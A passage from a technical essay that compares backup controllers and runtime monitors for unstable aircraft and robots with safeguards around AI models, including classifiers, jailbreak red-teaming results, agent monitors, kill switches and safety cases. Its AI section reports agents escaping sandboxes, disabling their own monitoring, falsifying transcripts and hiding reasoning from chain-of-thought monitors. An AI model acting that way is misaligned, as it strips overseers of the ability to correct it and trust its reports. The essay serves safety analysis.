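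| System | What the learned part controlled | What provided the stability |
|---|---|---|
| F-15, 2000s | Corrections to surface commands | Conventional law, with the network's corrections |
| X-62A, 2022–23 | Manoeuvres | Conventional law |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Manoeuvres and firing advice | Conventional law |
| InnoCube, 2025 | Reaction wheels | The network, on a vehicle that does not diverge quickly |
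| Swift, 2022 | Thrust and rotation rates | The network, above a conventional rate controller |
| Delft drone, 2025 | Motors | The network |
| TCV tokamak, 2022 | All 19 control coils | The network, after the handover |

The last two rows show that a learned controller can stabilise a fast, unstable system by itself. They give little evidence of how often one would fail over thousands of hours, because a drone race lasts minutes and a TCV experiment a few seconds.

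A controller's reliability is also easier to measure when its failures do little harm. Eight of Swift's ten defeats involved a collision with a gate or the other drone, so its developers could measure its failure rate directly, study each crash and fly again. Losing control of the plasma ends an experiment on TCV, but the machine can run another the same day. Developers of a crewed aircraft cannot gather evidence this way and have to infer a very low failure rate from flights in which nothing went wrong.

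## Backup controllers when switching off is not an option

Test flights cannot show that a learned controller fails rarely enough to stabilise a crewed aircraft on its own. Runtime assurance can instead limit the harm from failures by monitoring the controller during operation and overriding it while the aircraft can still recover.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system. A backup controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A monitor selects which of the two controls the system.

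*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a program for sorting lists. A fast, unverified program does the sorting, while a small verified one prevents it from altering any items and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correct answer, usually quickly.

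A monitor often can't determine whether a flight-control command is correct, so in the Simplex architecture it rejects a command only if the aircraft might end up in a state from which the backup controller could not recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex control law for normal use and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's. Under the normal law, the 777 should stay within the range of states that the simpler law can keep stable.

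A list does not change while the slow sorting program starts, but an unstable aircraft keeps diverging until a controller acts. The aircraft's backup must therefore be powered, receiving current sensor readings and calculating commands before it is needed.

The backup's stored values must also be current. While another controller is flying the aircraft, an integrator in the backup can keep adding up an error that the backup cannot correct, until its command reaches the limit. Switching to the backup would then move the control surface abruptly to one side. Engineers prevent this by making those stored values follow the commands in use.

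NASA had to synchronise a digital primary control system with an analogue backup on the F-8. *Mechanization of and experience with a triplex fly-by-wire backup control system* describes the problems of matching the two. Six pilots made 42 flights with the backup system, totalling 58 hours, and found the handling satisfactory. The F-8's airframe was stable, so a rough handover was less dangerous than on an unstable aircraft.

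### How quickly the backup must take over

In the one-variable model of an unstable aircraft, an uncorrected deviation x grows at rate a, and full control deflection can correct it only while x is below L = bU/a. T is the time from the first bad command until the backup takes control.

If the faulty controller merely goes silent and leaves the surface at neutral, the result is an ordinary outage. The backup can recover only if x was below

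L e^(−aT)

when the fault began.

A wrong command is worse than no command. If the controller drives the surface fully the wrong way, the deviation changes at the rate ax + bU, which equals a(x + L). The sum x + L therefore grows by a factor of e^(aT). For x to be below L when the backup takes over, it must have started below

L(2e^(−aT) − 1).

This limit reaches zero when e^(aT) = 2, which is when T equals the time to double. The table shows both limits for a = 6 per second.

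| Time to detect and switch | Largest recoverable deviation if the controller goes silent | Largest recoverable deviation if it commands full deflection the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 s | 86% of L | 72% of L |
| 0.05 s | 74% of L | 48% of L |
| 0.1 s | 55% of L | 10% of L |
| 0.116 s (time to double) | 50% of L | 0 |
| 0.15 s | 41% of L | None |

A monitor that takes longer to respond than the aircraft's time to double cannot save the aircraft from the worst wrong command, even if it was flying perfectly steadily when the fault began. By then no controller could recover the aircraft, so a better backup controller would not help.

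A slow actuator reduces the largest recoverable deviation, even though it also delays the wrong command. With a switching time of 0.1 seconds, the largest recoverable deviation falls from 10 per cent of L to about 3 per cent if the surface starts at neutral and takes a third of a second to reach its stop.

Engineers can gain time by restricting how far the learned controller may move the surface. If it can command only a fraction f of full deflection, the limit becomes L((1 + f)e^(−aT) − f). With f at a quarter and T at 0.1 seconds, the aircraft can recover from 44 per cent of L instead of 10 per cent. The monitor then has 0.27 seconds before recovery becomes impossible, more than twice the time to double. But the learned controller can handle only small disturbances by itself, so a conventional law has to supply the rest of the correction.

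A monitor that waits for proof of a fault may act too late, so some monitors look ahead. Henzinger and colleagues calculate how far ahead a monitor must look. If it reads the aircraft's state every ε seconds and the backup needs h seconds of warning, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish within ε seconds. For example, if the monitor takes a reading every 10 milliseconds and the backup needs 50 milliseconds of warning, the monitor must look 70 milliseconds ahead.

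A monitor that looks ahead can raise false alarms. If it has no information about the controller, it has to allow for full deflection in the wrong direction throughout those 70 milliseconds. With a = 6, it would override the controller whenever x exceeded 31 per cent of L, even if the controller was about to make the right correction. Ordinary gusts might then trigger the backup often, and the aircraft would lose much of the benefit of the learned controller.

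### The X-29's reversion modes

Rogers Smith, a former Calspan test pilot who made 97 flights in the X-29, recalls in the foreword to Johnsen's *Sweeping forward* (2013) that several experts had written to warn against flying it because it was too unstable. *Linearized Aerodynamic and Control Law Models of the X-29A Airplane* (Bosworth, 1992) gives a time to double of about 135 milliseconds in one of the aircraft's least stable conditions. This agrees with the instability of 5.1 per second in Grauer's model.

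The X-29's normal control law ran on three digital computers. All three used the same software, so the aircraft had three backup analogue computers with a simpler control law, known as analogue reversion. It also had a digital backup mode, which the programme removed during flight testing.

Earls and Sitz (1989), in *Initial Flight Qualification and Operational Maintenance of X-29A Flight Software*, explain that the X-29A's digital and analogue computers all continuously produced commands for every control surface. Electronic circuits selected which set to use, so switching to the analogue backup did not require starting a computer.

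The X-29A's backup control law was much simpler than the normal one. In pitch, it stabilised the aircraft using only pitch rate, whereas in ordinary flight the normal law also used acceleration and changed its gains with several flight conditions. *Operational Viewpoint of the X-29A Digital Flight Control System* (Chacon and McBride, 1988) reports that the backup had its own three rate gyros and its own pressure sensors. The two systems were not fully separate, because the digital system could use the backup gyros if its own failed.

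Even the X-29's most basic control mode stabilised the aircraft. It was called "direct electrical link", which suggests that the pilot's stick moved the control surfaces directly. Chacon and McBride call the name misleading, because the mode could keep the aircraft stable if something failed around take-off or landing. With a true direct link, the pilot of an unstable aircraft would have to stabilise it.

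The flight computers used a "reasonability test" to catch software mistakes. If the computers commanded a surface to move faster than a preset rate, the system automatically switched to analogue reversion. The test did not require knowing the right command. The computers recalculated most of the control law every 25 milliseconds. If detecting the fault and switching took two of these cycles, an aircraft with the X-29's instability could survive the worst wrong command from a deviation of up to 55 per cent of L.

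The X-29's designers had hoped to use one fixed set of gains in the backup controller, but simulations showed that this would not cover the whole flight envelope. The aircraft therefore flew within a reduced envelope until engineers installed a redesigned system in autumn 1985.

Engineers disabled the X-29A's automatic switch to its analogue backup for flight at high angles of attack. Bauer, Clarke and Burken (1995), in *Flight Test of the X-29A at High Angle of Attack*, report that simulations had predicted wing rock, a rolling oscillation that the backup would damp poorly. If the oscillation developed fully, the pilot would be unable to bring the angle of attack below 40 degrees. Large, fast control-surface movements were also normal at these angles and could have triggered the reasonability test. An automatic switch might therefore have replaced a working controller with one that could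 barely recover the aircraft.

NASA created a new digital mode that still limited the surface commands to reasonable rates but left the pilot to select the backup. It also stopped testing the primary and backup systems in all flight conditions, and tested only the new mode at high angles of attack. Engineers also fitted a parachute to the tail to pull the aircraft out of a spin. Wing rock was milder in flight than predicted, so the backup might have done better than the simulations suggested.

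The X-29 flight tests provide good evidence that the backup control law could fly the aircraft, because pilots selected it deliberately and engineers compared its behaviour with their models. They provide less evidence about automatic switching in a real emergency. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) reports that no fault caused a switch during the first seven months of testing. The team rehearsed failures in a simulator before each flight.

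### Correcting commands before they take effect

A filter placed between the controller and the actuator can correct a bad command before the surface moves. Many such filters use a barrier function B, which is negative in unsafe states, to test each command instead of certifying a finished controller. Engineers then call it a control barrier function. With the aircraft's motion written as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter permits a command u only if

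∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is how fast B is changing. The function α is zero when B is zero and increases with B, so it limits how quickly the aircraft may approach the boundary at each distance from it.

For the one-variable aircraft with a = 6, set L = 1 and measure u as a fraction of full deflection, so that dx/dt = 6x + 6u. The barrier function for keeping x between −0.9 and 0.9 is again B = 0.81 − x², and suppose engineers choose α(B) = 6B. For positive x, the inequality becomes

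u ≤ −x + (0.81 − x²)/(2x).

At x = 0.3, the filter permits up to 90 per cent of full deflection in the wrong direction. At x = 0.6, it requires at least 22.5 per cent in the right direction, and at x = 0.9 it requires at least 90 per cent. If the learned controller's command meets the requirement, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest command that does.

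Filtering every command avoids much of the delay in detecting a fault and switching, although the filter still has to read the sensors and calculate its answer. On an unstable aircraft, the filter would also be a continuous control function, because every surface command would have to pass through it. If it froze, the aircraft would be lost even if the learned controller was working. Engineers would therefore have to make the filter as dependable as the backup, with redundant channels of its own.

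### Guardrails on the X-62A

Guardrails is the safety filter on the X-62A, a modified F-16 also known as VISTA. During flights in September 2024, the human pilot deliberately tried to break its limits. Singletary and colleagues published the results in 2026.

Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a level 180-degree turn, its backup manoeuvre. From this it calculates h, a measure of how much room would remain before the aircraft crossed a limit. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

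command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh).

When there is plenty of room, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. As the room runs out, λ rises towards one and the backup takes over. The constant β sets how late and how sharply this happens. Blending avoids the sudden change of control of some earlier safety systems and is quicker to compute than many other barrier-function methods.

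The flights tested three kinds of limit, separately and together:

- **Load factor.** The force on the pilot had to stay between 0.2 and 4 times normal gravity.
- **Altitude.** In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet.
- **Position.** The aircraft could not cross a virtual fence.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. It kept the aircraft within the altitude limits and prevented it from crossing the fence, even while the pilot rolled hard towards the fence for about 25 seconds. In one of the combined tests, the pilot repeatedly tried to breach the limits for ten minutes.

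The load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails restricted the commanded load factor, assuming that the aircraft would approach that value smoothly without overshooting, but the real aircraft's response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues suggest leaving a margin inside the limit or using a better model of the response.

The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The team could have reduced the bobbing by giving Guardrails more authority, but it preferred to leave the pilot some control. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and none of the limits prevented this.

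Guardrails produced only a load factor and a roll rate, and did not stabilise the F-16. Other software converted the load factor into a pitch rate, and the lower layers of the flight-control system calculated how to move the elevators, ailerons and rudder. Guardrails' model treated the aircraft as a single point with no angle of attack or sideslip. In that model, the load factor settles towards the commanded value by itself, so the instability is missing.

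This simplification was reasonable because the existing control system kept the aircraft stable. For the same reason, the tests provide little evidence about a learned controller in the stabilising loop. Guardrails could stop an AI pilot from flying into the ground, but if the control law that moved the surfaces failed, a command for a level turn would not save the aircraft. Fourteen successful tests would also be consistent with a failure rate of nearly one in five, even if future tests resembled them.

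### Simplex for neural networks

The original Simplex leaves the backup in control permanently once the monitor has switched to it. This is cautious, but the operator loses the advanced controller for the rest of the run after one brief mistake. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) add a way to hand control back to a neural network and use the network's unsafe commands to retrain it during operation.

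The safety argument still holds after this retraining because it depends on the monitor and the backup, which stay the same, and not on the network being right. However, the monitor must not return control to the network as soon as the system is just inside the switching threshold, or a network that keeps making the same mistake would cross it again almost immediately. A sensible rule would require a wider margin and limit how many times the monitor can return control.

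Black-Box Simplex, a design from Mehmood (2021), removes the need to verify the backup. The backup proposes a sequence of future commands, and the decision module checks whether the sequence would keep the system safe. If it would, the module lets the advanced controller's next command through and stores the sequence. If a later check fails, the module uses the last sequence that passed. The backup could be another neural network, because the module checks each sequence instead of the program that produced it.

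Stored commands cannot stabilise an unstable aircraft by themselves, because they do not respond to what happens after the check. With a = 6, a small error in the predicted state grows about 400-fold in one second. Mehmood's design includes a low-level controller between the commands and the physical system. On an unstable aircraft, that controller would have to stabilise the aircraft through feedback, and engineers would have to verify it separately.

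In their 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues also put a Simplex layer around learned controllers, and they propose using test results to set the monitor's thresholds. For an unstable aircraft, those tests would have to measure the longest time needed to detect a fault and switch, because the monitor could act too late in some cases even if the average time were short enough.

### What every monitor takes for granted

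A monitor's only information about the aircraft comes from sensors, so the F-22's frozen rate sensors or the F-117's crosswired gyros would have sent wrong data to both the monitor and the controller. Giving the monitor and backup their own sensors helps with such faults, as long as engineers wire and test those sensors separately.

The monitor also needs a model of the aircraft to determine when recovery is still possible. Suppose engineers set it up for an instability of 6 per second and a switching time of 0.1 seconds. They would expect the aircraft to survive the worst wrong command from a starting deviation of 10 per cent of L. If the real instability were 7, one-sixth higher than in the model, the time to double would be 0.099 seconds, which is shorter than the switching time, and the aircraft could not survive that command from any starting deviation.

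*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses this problem by adding a monitor for uncertainty about the system. The original switching rule checks whether the system is within the safe range of states. RSimplex can also switch to the backup based on the new monitor's output, even when the system is inside that range. The backup is designed to tolerate some error in the model of the system, so the method covers certain physical failures as well as software faults.

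An uncertainty monitor takes time to distinguish a change in the aircraft from an ordinary gust, and that time counts towards T. Engineers could shorten it by accepting more false alarms, but they would still need a backup that works on the changed aircraft. A controller designed for an intact tail may not help if part of the tail is missing.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Most industrial machines can be switched off safely when their controls fail. When someone presses the emergency stop on a robot arm, the motors lose power and brakes hold the joints. A humanoid robot, however, falls over when it loses power and may hit the person who pressed the button. A four-legged robot has a wider base but can also collapse if its joints go slack.

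The one-variable model applies almost directly to a standing robot. Treat the robot as an upright stick whose centre of mass stays at height H, and let p = √(g/H), where g is the acceleration of gravity. Let x be how far the centre of mass is ahead of the middle of the foot, and v its forward speed. Roboticists combine them into a single quantity, the capture point:

ξ = x + v/p, which changes at the rate dξ/dt = p(ξ − c).

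c is the point under the foot where the ground effectively pushes back. The robot moves c by turning its ankles, but c can't go beyond the edge of the foot, so the recoverable limit L is the distance from the middle of the foot to its edge. If ξ goes further than L, the robot must take a step or fall.

For a centre of mass 0.9 metres high, p is about 3.3 per second and the time to double is 0.21 seconds. Suppose the foot extends 10 centimetres either way from its middle, and the backup needs 0.1 seconds to take over. If the ankle controller stops sending commands but the legs stay stiff, the robot can recover from a capture point up to 7.2 centimetres from the middle. If the controller instead pushes as hard as it can in the wrong direction, the limit is 4.4 centimetres. Stepping can extend these limits only if the robot has room to step and its legs still work.

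Unlike an unstable aircraft, a robot can sit or lie down, after which its operator can safely cut the power. Its backup controller therefore has to work for only a few seconds, whereas an aircraft's has to work until landing. If a backup fails at random once in 1,000 hours, the chance that it fails is about one in 1,000 during an hour's flight home, but less than one in a million during the three seconds a robot takes to sit down.

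IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power, and category 2 is a controlled stop with the power left on. For a balancing robot, a controlled stop depends on the balance controller, which may be the part that has failed.

In 2025, a working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard specifically for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, including legged and some wheeled robots.

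Singletary and colleagues cite earlier work that also used barrier functions on four-legged and hopping robots, with models so simple that they left out balance. As on the X-62A, such a filter depends on another controller, and it can keep a robot away from people only while that controller keeps the robot upright. A safety case would have to show that the robot can still sit down after its walking controller fails, even in mid-stride or while carrying a load.

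## Always-on safeguards around AI models

A legged robot needs its balance controller for a few more seconds before its operator can safely cut the power. An operator can stop a language model in a data centre immediately, because it has no physical balance to maintain. Companies still run safeguards around their models at all times, and at first sight these resemble the flight computers of an unstable aircraft.

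### Which part is the airframe

In this comparison, the model is the airframe, the requests it receives are the gusts, and the software around the model is the controller. Classifiers, usually smaller models, score requests and replies as harmful or harmless. Monitors review what AI agents do during long tasks. Access limits determine who may use the model and which systems an agent may touch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes similar safeguards around the model, including sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated computing environment.

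It also lists alignment, which means training the model itself to behave as its developers intend. Alignment is more like an airframe's natural stability, because it is part of the model and keeps working when every outer layer is off.

In a 2025 test, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried a large set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Claude alone blocked 14 per cent of them, and adding classifiers around it raised that to more than 95 per cent. These were advanced attacks, so the 14 per cent figure is weak evidence of how Claude handles ordinary requests.

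### A published safeguard system

Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that the first version raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 per cent.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its successor, which works in two stages. As the model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds them up to give a harm score. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already done most of the computation. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the request and the reply together, and the system combines the two scores:

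final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score.

The researchers combined a probe with a classifier partly because their scores are less closely correlated than those of two classifiers. They ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged one query in 2,000 for refusal.

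Anthropic also paid people to attack this system and three earlier designs. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is a single method that drew out answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production queries refused |
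|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading request and reply together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest generation adds less than 1 per cent to the computing needed to run a model, compared with 23.7 per cent for the previous generation, if that matched the original version. The gain in robustness is less certain, because it is inferred from testers finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have expected to find 3.7, with a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

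It takes more computing to monitor agents. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that begins with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to the findings. The company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

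### What happens when the layer stops

If attackers send a model 100 advanced jailbreaks an hour, about 4 succeed while the classifiers are running and 86 succeed when the classifiers are off, at the rates in Anthropic's 2025 test. Losing the classifiers therefore raises the harm rate about twentyfold, and it stays at that level, whereas an uncorrected deviation in the X-29, with its instability growth rate of 6 per second, grows twentyfold in half a second and keeps growing.

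The model does not change during a classifier outage. Someone who asks for help with a tax form gets the same answer as before, and the model does not drift further from safe behaviour as the outage continues. The classifiers are therefore a protective function rather than a continuous control function, although a busy service may receive harmful requests constantly.

Long-running agents fit the comparison better because each step they take changes the situation for the next. An agent that has misread its task may create files, obtain access and then build on both. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that such models' persistence gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. That could produce something like divergence, but more opportunities for error do not by themselves make each error grow. Calling an agent unstable in the engineering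 sense would require showing that small departures from its task usually grow when nobody intervenes.

### Stopping safely

OpenAI has built a central switch, called Control Room, for its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. When that job next requests output from the model, the computers check its permission and refuse. The delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it.

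If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all the requests it governs. Engineers call this failing closed. An unstable aircraft can't fail closed, because it would crash without its control commands.

Checks can also be slower and more thorough when a system can tolerate delay. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) had a varied panel of AI validators vote on each change an agent proposed to a cloud computing system. The panel approved 0.3 per cent of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5 per cent for a single validator, although validators from the same model family can share errors. The median vote took 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. A four-second delay is acceptable for a database change, but not for a control command on an aircraft as unstable as the X-29.

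Companies have stopped and restarted their models. In 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access with new monitoring. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also held back some large training runs while it raised its safety requirements, and restarted one on 28 August.

Halting the model still deprives customers of the service, which matters more as they come to depend on it. It also does not undo what an agent has already done. A deleted file stays deleted, and a program the agent started elsewhere may keep running. A safety case that relies on halting therefore has to cover the agent's effects on other systems as well as its output.

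### The nearest thing to a time to double

Nobody seems to have measured a time to double for an AI model. The closest published figures describe how long a problem takes to reach some limit.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) simulates a case in which a universal jailbreak, a method that works on practically any request, suddenly defeats a deployed AI assistant's safeguards. Harm is delayed because novices need months to turn the assistant's answers into a large-scale attack. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable threshold. The developer needs one month to respond, so it can repair the safeguards or restrict access in time.

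This comparison has the same form as the one between an aircraft's divergence and its switching time, except that the simulated risk climbs and then levels off, because the number of people attempting an attack is limited. The three-month figure comes from example settings, not measurements, and Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response time arbitrarily. They leave open what a developer should do about attacks that take only days.

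The other figure comes from a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its current monitoring, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A day is ample time for a switch that takes 35 seconds, if someone reads the alert and acts on it. But this is one company's estimate for one incident, and future agents may move faster.

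### Gusts that search for a weakness

An attacker looks for the flight condition in which an aircraft is weakest, so a failure rate measured in random gusts does not predict how often the aircraft would fail under attack.

One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a useful figure only if future attempts resemble a random sample of the past ones. If they did, a tester could use the method applied to flight hours to claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 2.4 attempts in 100,000 succeed. But the person who found the vulnerability after 30 hours could then have used it again, so the success rate for anyone who knows how to exploit it may be close to 100 per cent.

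The effort needed to find a weakness is therefore a better measure than the share of attempts that fail. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,736 hours. If 1,000 equally skilled attackers each spent ten hours on an unchanged system, they would find between five and six on average, with less than a 1 per cent chance of finding none. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts working outside the paid programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence.

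Developers have some advantages that aircraft designers lack. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that bans suspicious accounts, pays people for jailbreaks they discover, and retrains its models every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has found. Evading a classifier can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that two evasion methods lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one method and 49 per cent with the other. The difference suggests that an attacker might find another method that reduces accuracy less.

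### When the model can act on its safeguards

The F-117's gyros were crosswired by accident, and the airframe did not cause the error. An AI agent with access to the software that supervises it can change that software. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing routine work weakened the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

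An agent can also alter the evidence that a monitor reads. The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Henry quotes METR's finding that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. The agents had expected a scorer to read the transcripts, so they were probably trying to improve their results rather than to deceive investigators, but either motive makes the transcripts less reliable as evidence.

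Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately keep incriminating information out of this text, and seems more likely to do so when it suspects someone is watching. It quotes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the ability to monitor models has "no good substitute now". Activation probes do not depend on what the model writes, which is one reason to put them beneath text monitors. Henry also favours reading a model's internal computation, but cites a Google DeepMind team's judgement that most existing techniques work poorly for agents on long tasks.

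Redundancy calculations assume that channels fail independently. An agent that is trying to finish a task might disable whichever check is in its way and then try to disable the next one, so adding layers helps only if the agent cannot access them.

Failing closed removes part of the problem, because an agent that disabled Control Room would stop its own output. But a monitor whose alerts no longer arrive looks the same as one that has found nothing, much as the F-22's three frozen sensors appeared healthy because they agreed. Engineers can detect this failure by regularly sending the monitor a known bad example and stopping the agent if no alert comes back. The test has to run outside the agent's control, and the agent must not be able to tell the test examples from real ones.

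### How published safety cases argue

Safety cases for AI models borrow from defence engineering. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the British military definition of a safety case and distinguishes two arguments about misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to help with serious harm. Once a model is capable enough, the developer must instead argue that its safeguards are adequate.

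The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has set out a five-step procedure for the second kind of argument. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers and assesses evidence about them over two steps, and explicitly argues how that evidence bears on the requirement. The example by Clymer and colleagues follows these steps, and three of the institute's researchers helped write it.

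That example begins with the claim that an assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one identified route.
- With the safeguards and the company's procedures in place, that route stays below the threshold.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

For the second claim, the developer hires a red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, and records how long they need. Suppose a novice needs r answers from the assistant and would ask for Q a day. Without safeguards this takes r/Q days. With them it takes

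r/Q + E(r) days,

where E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for all r requests. If a novice needs 200 answers at 10 a day, the work takes 20 days. If the red team's results imply another 40 days of evasion, it takes 60. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers would persist for 60 days instead of 20, and multiplies by their chance of success and the damage they would cause. Subtracting the same figure for a world without the assistant gives the added risk. A universal jailbreak is so damaging because an attacker pays its cost once, so E(r) hardly grows with r.

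Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and many of its supporting claims rest on expert judgement. It improves on a bare failure rate by including the attacker's search for weaknesses. The red team must be at least as skilled and motivated as real attackers, and it must keep working after release, because more people will then be searching.

The third claim has the least support. Clymer and colleagues cite the company's own commitments and argue that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. They wrote this in 2025 about a chat assistant and human attackers. A company whose AI agents now edit its software would also have to show that those agents cannot remove the safeguards, even when they believe they are following ordinary instructions.

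### Which layer should carry the case

OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring mainly as a way to see what its models do. A good argument for this is that trained-in behaviour is present in every copy of the model, adds no delay, and cannot be left switched off, as the monitoring was in July. Aircraft designers have the same reason to prefer a stable airframe when their other requirements allow one.

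OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. That is a real improvement, but a monitor raised the flags, so some of the reduction could come from behaviour that it missed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, and discusses whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. This problem does not arise when measuring an aircraft's static margin, which does not depend on whether the aircraft is in a wind tunnel.

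Google DeepMind and Clymer and colleagues show how a safety case about misuse can rest on safeguards outside the model. The argument can start by assuming that the model would answer every harmful request, and the effort that the safeguards add to misuse is then measured. It still depends partly on alignment, because Clymer and colleagues have to claim that the model behaves in the red team's tests as it will in service. They support this partly by saying that models in 2025 could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through testing, which is weaker evidence for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Their other reason, that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, still applies.

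The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's remark is about a model misbehaving on its own and the misuse cases are about people misusing one. Outer layers are the better foundation against human attackers, since a red team can measure how hard they are to defeat. For an agent with access to its own developer's systems, the outer layers work only while the agent does not tamper with them or cannot reach them. Engineers can check restrictions on its access with ordinary security methods, without having to establish the model's goals.

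## A safety case for a learned stabilising controller

Safety cases for AI models follow a form of argument that older industries adopted after disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces it to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire, the 1974 Flixborough factory explosion and the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform fire. British safety law had mostly prescribed precautions for each industry, and it could not keep up with new technology. The Military Aviation Authority's manual describes the replacement, in which the law sets goals and operators must show how they meet them. Nuclear sites have needed safety cases since 1965, offshore platforms since the 1990s and British military aircraft since 2002.

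The United States cleared the F-117 through its own military system-safety and flight-clearance practice. The main American standard for this work is MIL-STD-882. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, a thread on a safety engineers' mailing list, points out that the standard does not create a safety-case regime, because developers must follow set procedures and cannot choose their own argument. Such standards may still rest on an argument. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* suggests that the people who write a standard work out why its evidence should be enough, but usually don't record their reasoning.

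Any description of the F-117's assurance as a safety case is therefore a reconstruction. Farley's account of the first flight and Silz's account of the test plans describe what the team did, but not why the Air Force considered the shortened test programme sufficient. A reader can sort the ballast, the simulator work and the NT-33 flights into claims and evidence, but has to supply the argument that connects them.

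### Three methods for building a case

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most common way to draw a safety argument. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how engineers split it into smaller claims, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Engineers keep splitting claims until evidence can support each one directly. In Hawkins's example, the top goal is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. Context boxes define the terms "adequately safe" and "routine use", and the strategy splits the goal by hazard, such as low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

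Hawkins also separates arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. For example, "the backup can recover the aircraft" is a claim about risk, and "the simulator used to test the backup was accurate" is a reason for confidence in that claim. Cases that mix the two tend to become long and hard to follow.

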